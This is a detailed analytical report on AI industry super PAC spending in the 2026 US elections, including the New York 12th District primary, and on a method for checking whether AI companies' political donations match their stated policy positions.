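| Spending | $1 million for | $2 million for | $3 million against |
| Candidate's score | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Comparison average | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
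| Amount × direction × score | +0.5 | −2 | −3 |
| The same, relative to the comparison | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

The spending score is (0.5 − 2 − 3) ÷ 6, or −0.75. The relative score is (0 − 1 − 1.5) ÷ 6, or −0.42. The network still leans against regulation on the relative score, but much less, because Baker's rivals also leaned against regulation and Cole's rivals were fairly keen on it too. The money for Adams adds nothing to the relative score because Adams's views are typical of safe incumbents in the party.

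A network that ignored AI policy should have a relative score near zero, but with only a few large races, it could score high or low by luck. The analyst should therefore also calculate the real networks' scores without the largest race. Bores's race alone accounts for 22% of Leading the Future's spending and 56% of Public First's.

### The New York 12th District primary

Bores, a former computer engineer, led the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, as a member of the State Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken the original bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. According to CNBC, Leading the Future opposed the original bill but supported the final version, and it fought Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

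Bores ran for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is among the most Democratic in the country, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively choose the next member. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores said the race began with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him. Other groups then spent heavily to help him, including Public First and You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

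Bores's rivals used this support against him. Fortune (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, suggested in a debate that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies backing him. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future also said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress.

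Lasher won with 39% of the vote, Bores came second and Schlossberg was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". But according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), he had supported the RAISE Act, and he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

The attack on Bores therefore didn't keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. If both men score +1 for duties on developers, the money against Bores scores −1 on its own but zero relative to Lasher, and the money for Bores likewise goes from +1 to zero. A finer scale might place Bores above Lasher because Bores had pushed for a stricter bill, but the gap would still be small for the amount spent. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

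Both networks spent more on this race than on any other, and they may have done so partly to influence politicians outside it. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning other politicians not to push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who did. Larsen similarly said that OpenAI had threatened to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. Bores also warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers.

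Leading the Future's spending fits this explanation. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, supported 16 Democrats and opposed only Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). It spent $8.16 million against him but no more than $1.43 million on any of the others. If it had mainly wanted to make the next Congress less favourable to regulation, it could have spread that money over several races where the leading candidates disagreed about AI.

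An attack meant as a warning is better evidence of what a donor opposes than of what it wants. Leading the Future's attack on Bores strongly suggests that it didn't want laws as strict as his original bill. The attack doesn't show that the network opposes all regulation, and its support for the final RAISE Act is some evidence that it doesn't.

It is also unclear whether the warning worked. One observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Other politicians may have learned that AI donors can spend $8 million on one state legislator. Bores's defeat doesn't settle the question, because Lasher was already the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

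### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI spending supporting Bores range from $5.5 million to $19 million. The earliest comes from a 4 June snapshot of Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, nearly three weeks before the vote.

| Source | Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Whose spending counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 June | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC; Think Big |
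| Brown and colleagues | 17 June | Over $10 million | $7.6 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic; Think Big |
| Rogelberg | 26 June | $19 million | $8 million | Super PACs favouring AI safety rules; Leading the Future |
| Citation Needed | 22 October | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores; Think Big against |

The figures for spending against Bores differ because they all cover one network, whose spending grew as the primary approached. The later figures for spending in support of him differ mainly because they include different groups. The $13.2 million figure covers only Public First's Democratic arm, while the $19 million figure also covers allied groups, which probably account for most of the remaining $6 million. Two of these allies, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had already spent about $2.5 million by 4 June.

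Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First, which matches the $13.2 million and $8.2 million apart from rounding. Rogelberg's $27 million covers all the groups on both sides. Both totals are reasonable, but only Sledge's shows how much the two networks spent against each other. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, says Public First spent about $15 million on Bores, which is harder to match to the other figures.

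National totals differ for the same reasons. OpenSecrets counted $43.3 million in AI super PAC spending by June, while Transformer's count had passed $50 million by 26 June. These trackers follow different groups, so the gap between them doesn't mean that spending jumped by $7 million. Comparing two figures from the same tracker is safer. Tech Influence Watch had counted $55.5 million in federal races by mid-August, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by early November, according to Stan. Its count therefore rose by about $23 million after mid-August.

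### The general election

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in races where the outcome was in doubt. They were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge found from FEC records and independent race ratings that, by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. It ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

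The network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Its Republican arm had spent $374,286 supporting Senator Lindsey Graham for the seat, according to Citation Needed, before another candidate, Darline Graham, entered a special Republican primary in August. She won the runoff against Representative Ralph Norman with 52.5% of the vote, according to McGraw Hill's *Darline Graham Wins South Carolina Senate Primary*. The network then backed her in the general election, which she lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

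News reports just after the election put AI spending for Darline Graham at $4.1 million to $4.8 million. By early December, the total for American Mission and Building the Future had reached $5.2 million, probably because late reports came in. That total includes money spent on her primary runoff.

The results in South Carolina and six other races with AI money were:

| Race | AI spending | Result |
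|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
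| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |

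Apart from the South Carolina total, these figures come from White. The side favouring AI safeguards did better in these races but didn't win them all, and the Republicans it backed faced the same difficult year as those backed by Leading the Future. The Colorado result is the easiest to connect to AI policy, because Rutinel had sponsored a bill that *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill.

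Some headlines about the election combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. White counted $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side of competitive races called by 4 November. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total is very weak evidence about AI donors.

Win rates can be just as misleading, because super PACs can raise them by backing candidates who would have won anyway. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs. Fairshake's candidates won more than 90% of their races overall. They won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

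White classifies races by the Cook Political Report's late-October ratings, counting "Toss-up" and "Lean" races as competitive and "Likely" and "Solid" races as safe. Because the ratings predate the election, an analyst can't decide afterwards that a lost race must have been competitive. However, the ratings apply only to the general election. New York's 12th District was safe for Democrats in November, but its primary was the most expensive AI contest of the year. An analyst should therefore rate primaries separately.

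Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. That could explain why the networks spent so little on contested general elections and why Leading the Future left so much money unspent.

Networks that work with both parties may focus on primaries partly because they gain little from helping a Republican beat a Democrat unless the two disagree about AI. They can have more influence in the primary for a safe seat, where the winner is almost certain to enter Congress and the candidates often agree on most other issues. A network that cared only about AI policy might therefore spend most of its money on primaries even if AI were popular.

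This reasoning doesn't explain why Leading the Future then spent money on safe seats in the general election. White thinks such spending is meant to buy or reward loyalty and to improve the super PAC's record. That would make it a way to seek access, much like a corporate PAC's gift to a committee chair, only larger. But Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups were supporting "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. An issue score can help decide between these explanations. If the safe candidates a network backed are no friendlier to its position than other safe candidates in their party, access is the better explanation.

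### Ads that never mention AI

The ads are a poor guide to the donors' aims. Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million through their super PACs in nearly 50 races by early November, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to Curi. One ad from American Mission called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to compete with China. Fortune (2024) reported that cryptocurrency super PACs also avoided mentioning crypto in their ads in important races that year.

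Leading the Future and Public First probably both avoided the subject of AI because it didn't decide many votes. A survey by Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Leading the Future may also have been hiding an unpopular cause, but that wouldn't explain why Public First avoided the subject. In a March poll cited by Rogelberg, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so a group calling for safeguards had little reason to hide its position.

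A super PAC chooses candidates to suit its donors but writes ads to persuade voters. An ad about immigration is therefore no evidence that the donors care about immigration, and an ad that leaves out AI doesn't mean they are indifferent to it. Leaving AI out of ads also makes election results harder to interpret, because voters who saw only those ads weren't choosing between the two networks' AI policies.

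Other groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates from both parties over their positions on it, and the Democratic group Tomorrow Together ran ads about Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Such ads are better evidence of a group's policy aims because they publicly commit it to a position. They also show the winners more clearly which policy the group expects them to support.

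## Writing down what a company has said, and comparing it with the giving

An ad that attacks a candidate over AI commits the group that paid for it to a position, but company statements are often too vague to commit anyone to one. Suppose an AI company says "we support thoughtful regulation" and its executives then spend $10 million to defeat legislators who wrote AI safety bills. The company can reply that those bills weren't thoughtful. The statement would have been just as consistent with spending the money to help the same legislators. Because no gift can contradict the statement, no gift can confirm it, and an analyst should leave it out of the comparison.

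"We support SB 53" is more useful than a general statement because anyone can look up what the law requires, who voted for it and who wants Congress to override it.

### Turning statements into entries

A usable entry has five parts: one named policy, the company's stance on it, the strength of the stance, a date and a source. Here is how an analyst might code four statements by Larkfield, an invented AI developer:

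| What Larkfield said or did | Policy | Stance | Strength | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI needs smart guardrails" | None | Leave out | | | |
| "The law should require independent audits" | Outside audits | For | 1: general approval | 10 February 2025 | Company blog |
| "We urge you to pass the audit bill" | Outside audits | For | 2: endorsement of a bill | 1 March 2025 | Letter to legislators |
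| Its lobbyists register against a reporting bill | Incident reporting | Against | 3: lobbying | 4 May 2025 | State lobbying record |

The strength of a company's stated position matters because expressing general approval carries almost no risk or expense. Endorsing a bill can annoy the legislators who oppose it, and lobbying also costs money. If a company praises audits on its blog while its lobbyists fight the audit bill, the analyst should keep both entries, compare the gifts with the stronger one and report the conflict.

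The policy field has to specify the version of a bill. Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act and supported the final one, so an entry reading only "RAISE Act: for" would be misleading.

The source field should show who spoke. If a company has endorsed audits but one of its executives has always opposed them, he doesn't contradict himself by funding other opponents. An analyst who plans to count executives' gifts should therefore code their personal statements separately from the company's.

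As with issue scores, whoever writes the entries shouldn't see the gifts until the entries are finished.

### Which policies to code

For AI developers in 2026, a reasonable list would be:

| Policy | What "for" means | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Congress should override state AI laws | The company may want to override only the weaker state laws |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, coded separately | The state should have this law | Support that came only once the bill was sure to pass |
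| Outside audits | The law should require independent checks of large developers | Voluntary audits, which are not a stance on the law |
| Incident reporting | The law should require developers to report serious incidents | Support for reporting, but only with long deadlines or narrow definitions |
| Liability | Developers should have to pay for certain harms their systems cause | Support that comes with legal protection for companies that follow a standard |
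| Chip export controls | The government should restrict sales of advanced AI chips to countries such as China | Chip makers lose sales, while developers may gain from weaker foreign rivals |

The analyst should choose the list of policies before looking at any company and use the same list for all of them. Many companies will have said nothing checkable about several of these policies, and the analyst should leave those rows blank.

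### What climate researchers learned about scoring

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has scored companies' statements on climate policy since 2015. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a database of about 600 companies, with up to several hundred pieces of evidence on each. Staff score each piece from −2 (opposes the policy) to +2 (strongly supports it). In an older InfluenceMap scoring guide, a statement supporting renewable energy legislation earned +1, while an action such as writing to a policymaker in support of emissions standards earned +2.

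InfluenceMap then takes a weighted average of the scores. Positions on specific policies count for more than general statements, and responses to government consultations count for more than most other sources. Evidence from the last three years counts most, and anything older than five years is excluded. If InfluenceMap finds no evidence from one type of source, it marks the cell "Not Scored" and spreads the weight over the others, so that missing evidence isn't counted as neutrality. It scores trade associations separately and gives each company a second score based on the associations it belongs to.

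InfluenceMap has also compared companies' pledges with their lobbying. It counted companies as at risk of greenwashing if they had announced a net zero target but didn't sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the Paris climate goals. DeSmog's *More than Half of World's Largest Companies' Net Zero Pledges Are False* (2023) reports that more than half of the large companies in the study fell into that group.

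The hardest statements to score are those that support a policy only under certain conditions. FuelsEurope (2023), which represents fuel manufacturers, called the rating it received from InfluenceMap "highly subjective". It complained, for example, about a score of −1 for a letter on the European Union's carbon market. The letter said that higher climate ambition should come with stronger protection for European industry, which competes with foreign companies that pay no carbon costs. FuelsEurope objected that it hadn't challenged the level of ambition.

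InfluenceMap (2024) replied that the −1 was justified because the European Commission planned to phase out free emission permits, the existing form of protection, and the letter opposed weakening that protection. InfluenceMap raised a different score from 0 to +1 because its staff had missed a definition in a footnote. The correction hardly changed FuelsEurope's overall result because InfluenceMap had 1,528 pieces of evidence on it.

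Both sides had a point about the letter, since FuelsEurope had taken two positions in it and InfluenceMap gave the letter a single score. Separate entries for the level of ambition and for free permits would have avoided much of the argument. The same approach works for an AI company that says it supports incident reporting as long as a federal law replaces the state ones. Its support for incident reporting and its support for preemption would be separate entries, since its gifts might fit one and contradict the other.

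### Nearly 10,000 corporate stances

*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study of what companies say and give. It covers 836 companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American public companies, at some point between 2008 and 2025. The researchers looked for public stances on nine issues that divide the parties, including climate change, abortion and guns, but not AI.

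The researchers started with 74,222 news articles and press releases. Software grouped repeated coverage of the same event, which left about 52,000 stories. Language models then picked out the stories in which a company or its chief executive had taken a side. After the models removed further duplicates and stories mainly about something else, 9,917 stances remained.

They checked the results in several ways:

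| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Look for 35 prominent stances suggested by ChatGPT | 32 were in the data, so about 9% were missing |
| Read 200 of the final entries, chosen at random | 7 (3.5%) weren't real stances |
| Look for 33 stances from an earlier list that other researchers had compiled by hand | 19 were in the data |

The researchers put the share of missing stances at about 9%, but the true share may be higher because prominent stances are the easiest to find. All 14 stances missing in the third check were joint ones, which the data recorded for only some of the companies involved. Anyone who copies this method for AI policy should therefore check the signatures on joint letters by hand.

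The check of whether the model could distinguish support from opposition also has a problem. The model agreed with human coders about 95% of the time, but it answered "support" in every case. It scored well because the companies nearly always supported the cause in question, so the result doesn't show that the model would detect a company opposing a bill.

Earlier software did much worse on a harder version of the task. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a research survey, reports scores between 31% and 57.3% for models that had to find and classify policy positions in InfluenceMap's documents. Today's models are surely better, but a person can still check every entry in a comparison of AI developers because it involves only a handful of companies.

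Conway and colleagues found that the number of stances companies took was only weakly related to their political spending. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, a 10% increase in lobbying spending was associated with a 3.1% increase in political donations but only a 0.7% increase in the number of stances. They found no statistically significant link between donations and stances. Donations rose before elections, while stances rose when an issue was in the news.

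The study compared the number of stances with the amount of money but didn't test whether the money went to politicians who agreed with the stances, so it doesn't show that companies' words and gifts are unrelated. A company that took ten stances in favour of climate action would look the same in these results whether it gave only to supporters of climate action or only to opponents.

There is also good reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. About 73% of the stances in the study publicised something the company was doing in its own business, such as a hiring programme, and another 24% expressed a view without any business reason. Only 3% backed a policy by citing the company's interests. A bank's view on voting rights has little effect on its profits, whereas an audit law could determine what an AI developer must do before releasing a model. Statements about AI rules are therefore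 probably closer to lobbying and should be more closely linked to donations.

The sample is also different. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft were among the ten companies that took the most stances, but OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the S&P 500 during those years.

The 73% figure is a useful warning for anyone coding AI companies' policy positions. A developer that publishes its own safety framework is describing its own conduct, without saying that the law should require every developer to publish one.

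### Earlier comparisons of words and political money

One of the simplest comparisons was a Reuters review, published by Fortune (2016), of 30 of the largest public companies that had signed President Obama's climate pledge in 2015. It found that the PACs of 25 had given to members of Congress on a list of "climate deniers" compiled by a group that campaigned for Obama's agenda.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the list had more than 130 names on it, about a quarter of Congress. A PAC that gave to 20 members chosen at random would have had a better than 99% chance of giving to at least one person on the list. The result mostly shows that corporate PACs give to a lot of people. A better test would be whether a PAC gave more to the people on the list than we would expect from its usual preference for powerful incumbents.

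Fich and Xu made a more careful comparison in *Is greed good for green firms?* (2022), summarised on a London School of Economics blog. They controlled for company size, industry, profitability and political leanings. When a company's environmental score rose from the middle of the range to the top, its gifts to politicians who obstruct climate policy rose by as much as 19%, but its gifts to pro-climate politicians did not rise. Greener companies may need more goodwill from politicians who distrust them. If so, these gifts are meant to gain access and are not a sign of hidden views.

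The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that presses companies to disclose their political spending, has done the most work of this kind. It calls contributions "misaligned" when they support candidates whose views contradict the company's values, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Report Alerts Companies to New Level of Risk from Political Spending* (2025). The center's *Courting Risk* (2024) traces company donations to the Republican Attorneys General Association, which helps elect Republican state attorneys general, and compares what the winners did in office with the donors' public statements.

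For example, the chief executive of Bank of America said in May 2022 that people should have access to abortion. The bank gave the association $225,820 between January 2014 and March 2024. The association had supported Lynn Fitch, the attorney general of Mississippi, who led the case in which the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

This is awkward for the bank, but a ten-year total doesn't show how much it gave after its chief executive took a position, and the bank had no control over which candidates the association helped. The Center for Political Accountability's *Conflicted Consequences* (2021) acknowledges that once a group pools its donors' money, nobody can trace a particular company's share. It also shows that companies and their trade associations gave $485 million to three Republican groups active in state politics and $265 million to three Democratic ones between the 2010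 and 2020 election cycles. A researcher who looks only at a donor's Republican gifts can easily find a contradiction that the donor's full record would weaken.

A third report from the Center for Political Accountability, *Seventy-Five Leading Public Companies Undercut Their Climate Change Commitments*, looked at companies with policies or pledges to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. It reported that 75 of them had helped fund attorneys general who went to court to block emissions cuts. However, a company can cut its own emissions and still think a federal emissions rule is bad. To show a contradiction, the researchers would have needed a statement from the company about the rule.

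The center's reports are collections of case studies, and the center chose the Republican association partly because the officials that group backed had clashed more often with companies' stated values. The reports show that conflicts exist. To show how common conflicts are, the reports would also have to count the gifts that matched what companies had said.

Most of the published criticism concerns the center's other main project, an index that scores companies on how openly they report political spending. In 2013, the heads of the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the National Association of Manufacturers told large companies that the index's method was flawed, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Nese (2016) argued in *CPA-Zicklin Index Chills Free Speech* that the index was meant to drive businesses out of policy debates.

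The index does not measure whether a company's gifts match its statements. AT&T scored 100 in 2023 and had given the Republican association $980,750. Openness has become fairly common, with about 41% of S&P 500 companies scoring 80 or higher by 2025, according to Inside Political Money's *Is Corporate Political Spending Becoming Bad for Business* (2026).

Altria and Pfizer both say they don't necessarily share all the views of the groups they fund, a defence that applies to nearly every gift in this section. It is surely true, and it is a good reason to check gifts against one policy at a time and to look at all of a donor's gifts together. The defence is less convincing when a group works mainly on one issue, as the AI super PACs do.

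### The comparison rule

The analyst takes one policy on which the company has a recorded stance, chooses an attribution rule (whether to count the company's own gifts, its executives', its staff's or its investors'), and collects the gifts made while the company held that stance. The next step is to give each recipient a relative issue score on that policy, which shows whether the recipient supports it more or less than others the donor could have backed. For a super PAC, this is the relative score of its spending. Then:

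Agreement = company's stance × average relative score of the recipients, weighted by dollars

The stance is +1 if the company is for the policy and −1 if it is against, so agreement is positive whenever the money and the words point the same way. The result is one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Agreement is +0.25 or higher |
| Contradictory | Agreement is −0.25 or lower |
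| Silent | These donors made no disclosed gifts while the company held the stance |
| Undetermined | Agreement is between −0.25 and +0.25, or less than half the money went to recipients with a known position |

The cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.5 are judgment calls, so it is best to fix them in advance and then check whether slightly different ones would change the verdicts. If the company has taken no stance on a policy, there is no verdict.

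The analyst then repeats the calculation for each of the other attribution rules and policies. The same gifts can be consistent with the company's statements on one policy and contradict them on another.

The date of a gift matters because companies change their positions. If a company opposed audits until 2025 and then endorsed them, its 2024 gift to opponents of audits matched what it was saying at the time. The date also matters because a donor to a new super PAC can't be sure whom it will support. A second gift, made after the donor has seen how the super PAC spent the first, is much better evidence of the donor's policy preferences.

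Someone may have spent money on politics even when a company is "silent." The company may be a federal contractor, or it may have used a channel that doesn't show up in election records. The Center for Political Accountability's *Maintaining an Ethical Compass in Turbulent Times* (2026) adds up the political spending that companies reported from 2015 to 2022. Of about $2.6 billion, more than half went to trade associations and only 12% to candidates, parties and political committees.

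### A worked example with invented numbers

Larkfield, the invented developer, endorsed outside audits on 10 February 2025 and still supports them in late 2026, so its stance is +1. Its chief executive gave $3 million in January 2025 to a super PAC that opposes candidates who want audits. The analyst leaves that gift out because Larkfield hadn't yet taken a position. In August 2025, Larkfield's executives gave the same super PAC $5 million, which the analyst counts.

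The table adds one group of donors at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Donors added | Amount | Agreement for this group alone | Agreement for all donors so far | Verdict for all donors so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's PAC | $0.2 million | +0.05 | +0.05 | Undetermined |
| Top executives | $5 million | −0.8 | −0.77 | Contradictory |
| Other employees | $1 million | +0.9 | −0.50 | Contradictory |
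| Investors | $10 million | +0.8 | +0.30 | Consistent |

The second combined figure, for example, is (0.2 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.8) ÷ 5.2, or −0.77.

A journalist who counted the executives' gifts could write that Larkfield's giving is inconsistent with its statements. Larkfield could cite the last row and reply that its backers have given money in support of audits. Both calculations would be correct. The executives' gifts are probably the better guide to what Larkfield will do, but an analyst who picks a counting rule after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion, so the analyst should present all four rows together.

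The separate columns for each group are more informative than the combined one. They show that Larkfield's executives and its other employees are on opposite sides, which readers can't tell from the combined verdict of "contradictory".

The date rule also affects the result. Including the $3 million gift from January would have lowered agreement in the last row from +0.30 to +0.13 and changed the verdict from consistent to undetermined.

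### Consistency is not safety

Suppose a second invented company opposes all AI safety laws and funds candidates who promise to block them. Its gifts match its statements, so it gets "consistent" on every policy. Larkfield gets "contradictory" under two of the four rules, even though it has endorsed an audit bill and its staff have spent $1 million, mostly helping people who want audits. Someone who treated the verdicts as a safety ranking would rank the second company above Larkfield.

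InfluenceMap tries to measure whether companies' positions are good, which requires an outside standard. It uses the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and governments' own climate proposals. *Demystifying InfluenceMap*, by Future 500, a consultancy that works with companies, points out that a company that sincerely disagrees with the standard may be able to do little to improve its rating. A similar score for AI companies would need a standard for which rules make AI safer, and that would be harder to agree on. The comparison rule avoids this problem by measuring each company only against its own statements.

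However, the rule favours companies that say little. A company that says only "we support thoughtful regulation" can never be rated "contradictory", while one that endorses specific bills risks that rating with every gift its executives make. Each verdict should therefore appear next to the stance it tests, with a count of the policies on which the company has said nothing that can be checked.

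## OpenAI and its president's donations

OpenAI says it has never given money to a candidate, a campaign or a super PAC. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million in 2025. Half of it went to Leading the Future, which was then campaigning for Congress to override state AI laws, including the kind OpenAI now endorses. Whether the donations contradict OpenAI's position depends partly on whether the Brockmans' money counts as OpenAI's. It also depends on timing, because OpenAI changed its position after the Brockmans had given.

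### What OpenAI has said

Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. In April 2026 the company backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill limiting when AI developers could be sued over catastrophic harm. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the bill would have protected only developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's representative called for federal rules to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", but accepted that state laws could help if they led towards a common federal system.

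Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach to liability and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic opposed it.

OpenAI then dropped SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls a much stronger bill. The Illinois House passed SB 315 on 27 May (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Third-party auditors will check whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026, *Show Your Work*), so a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass.

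OpenAI also suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for a federal law. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism". Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI wanted big states to copy one another and "de facto create a national standard".

Coded by the rules in the previous section, OpenAI's 2026 record looks like this:

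| Date | What OpenAI said or did | Policy | Stance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Argued for SB 3444 | Liability | Against (wanted limits on it) | 3: lobbying |
| By early June | Endorsed SB 315 | SB 315; outside audits | For | 2: endorsement of a bill |
| By early June | Named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as possible models for federal law | SB 53; the RAISE Act | For | 1: general approval |
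| 1 June | Said it supports "thoughtful regulation" and "strong safety standards" | None | Leave out | |
| September | Backed two bipartisan bills requiring independent audits | Outside audits | For | 2: endorsement of a bill |

The September entry comes from Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

OpenAI stopped supporting limits on liability, but that doesn't mean it now wants developers to pay for more of the harm they cause, so the table has no row for its stance on liability after May. The table also has no row for OpenAI's stance on preemption, because "reverse federalism" could mean either a federal minimum or a replacement for state laws.

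According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on AI rules. He also said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. He named no bill, so these remarks can't be compared with anyone's donations.

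### Who gave what

In February 2026, the week Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action, Lehane told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company wouldn't make similar donations any time soon. He told CNN that OpenAI wasn't contributing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). This is a reason to avoid intermediaries, but it doesn't indicate which AI laws the company wants. If OpenAI held federal contracts at the time, the law would have barred it from giving to super PACs anyway.

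OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the 1 June statement, said that the company had not given to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It didn't mention nonprofits. Lehane's assurance in his CNN interview had covered them, and a spokesperson later denied that OpenAI had given to Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. Outsiders can't check either assurance because such nonprofits don't have to publicly name their donors.

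The known gifts by people at OpenAI, mostly from Mission Local's review of federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026, are:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC | $25 million |
| Sam Altman | Senator Mark Warner (D) | $7,000 |
| Two employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
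| One employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 17 employees | Scott Wiener (D) | $93,000 |
| 16 employees | Alex Bores (D) | $86,000 |
| Other gifts by employees | Mark Warner (D) | $18,000 |

Published accounts often get the first of these amounts wrong. The Information and the Revolving Door Project both put the couple's gifts to Leading the Future at $50 million, which includes a second $25 million that the couple promised but didn't pay.

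Altman's giving is small and hard to interpret. Warner introduced an AI security bill that Mission Local describes as pro-regulation, but he is also the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so a donor seeking access would have a reason to support him too. Altman, once a prominent Democratic donor, declared himself "politically homeless" in July 2025 (Lutz, 2025, *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself 'politically homeless'*). In December 2024, he had planned to give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. In Fortune's published version of the Associated Press article *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country into the age of AI'* (2024), the headline attributes that gift to OpenAI, but the text describes it as a personal donation.

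The employees' $602,000 went almost entirely to supporters of AI safety laws. Three people gave two-thirds of it, so the total doesn't represent the views of OpenAI's staff as a whole. But the 33 or so gifts to Bores and Wiener, who both support such laws, came from a wider group. Employees at other companies tend to favour candidates their chief executive supports. At OpenAI, the biggest donors among the staff gave money to help a candidate whom their president's money was being used to defeat, so they clearly weren't copying him. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees are hard to replace and therefore have "quite a bit of power in the labor market".

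### Why the Brockmans gave

Before 2025, Greg Brockman's largest political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to the games and technology site Attack of the Fanboy. The Revolving Door Project also found a $2,700 gift in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman. In the second half of 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* that their gift matched the largest the super PAC received in that period and made up nearly a quarter of its fundraising.

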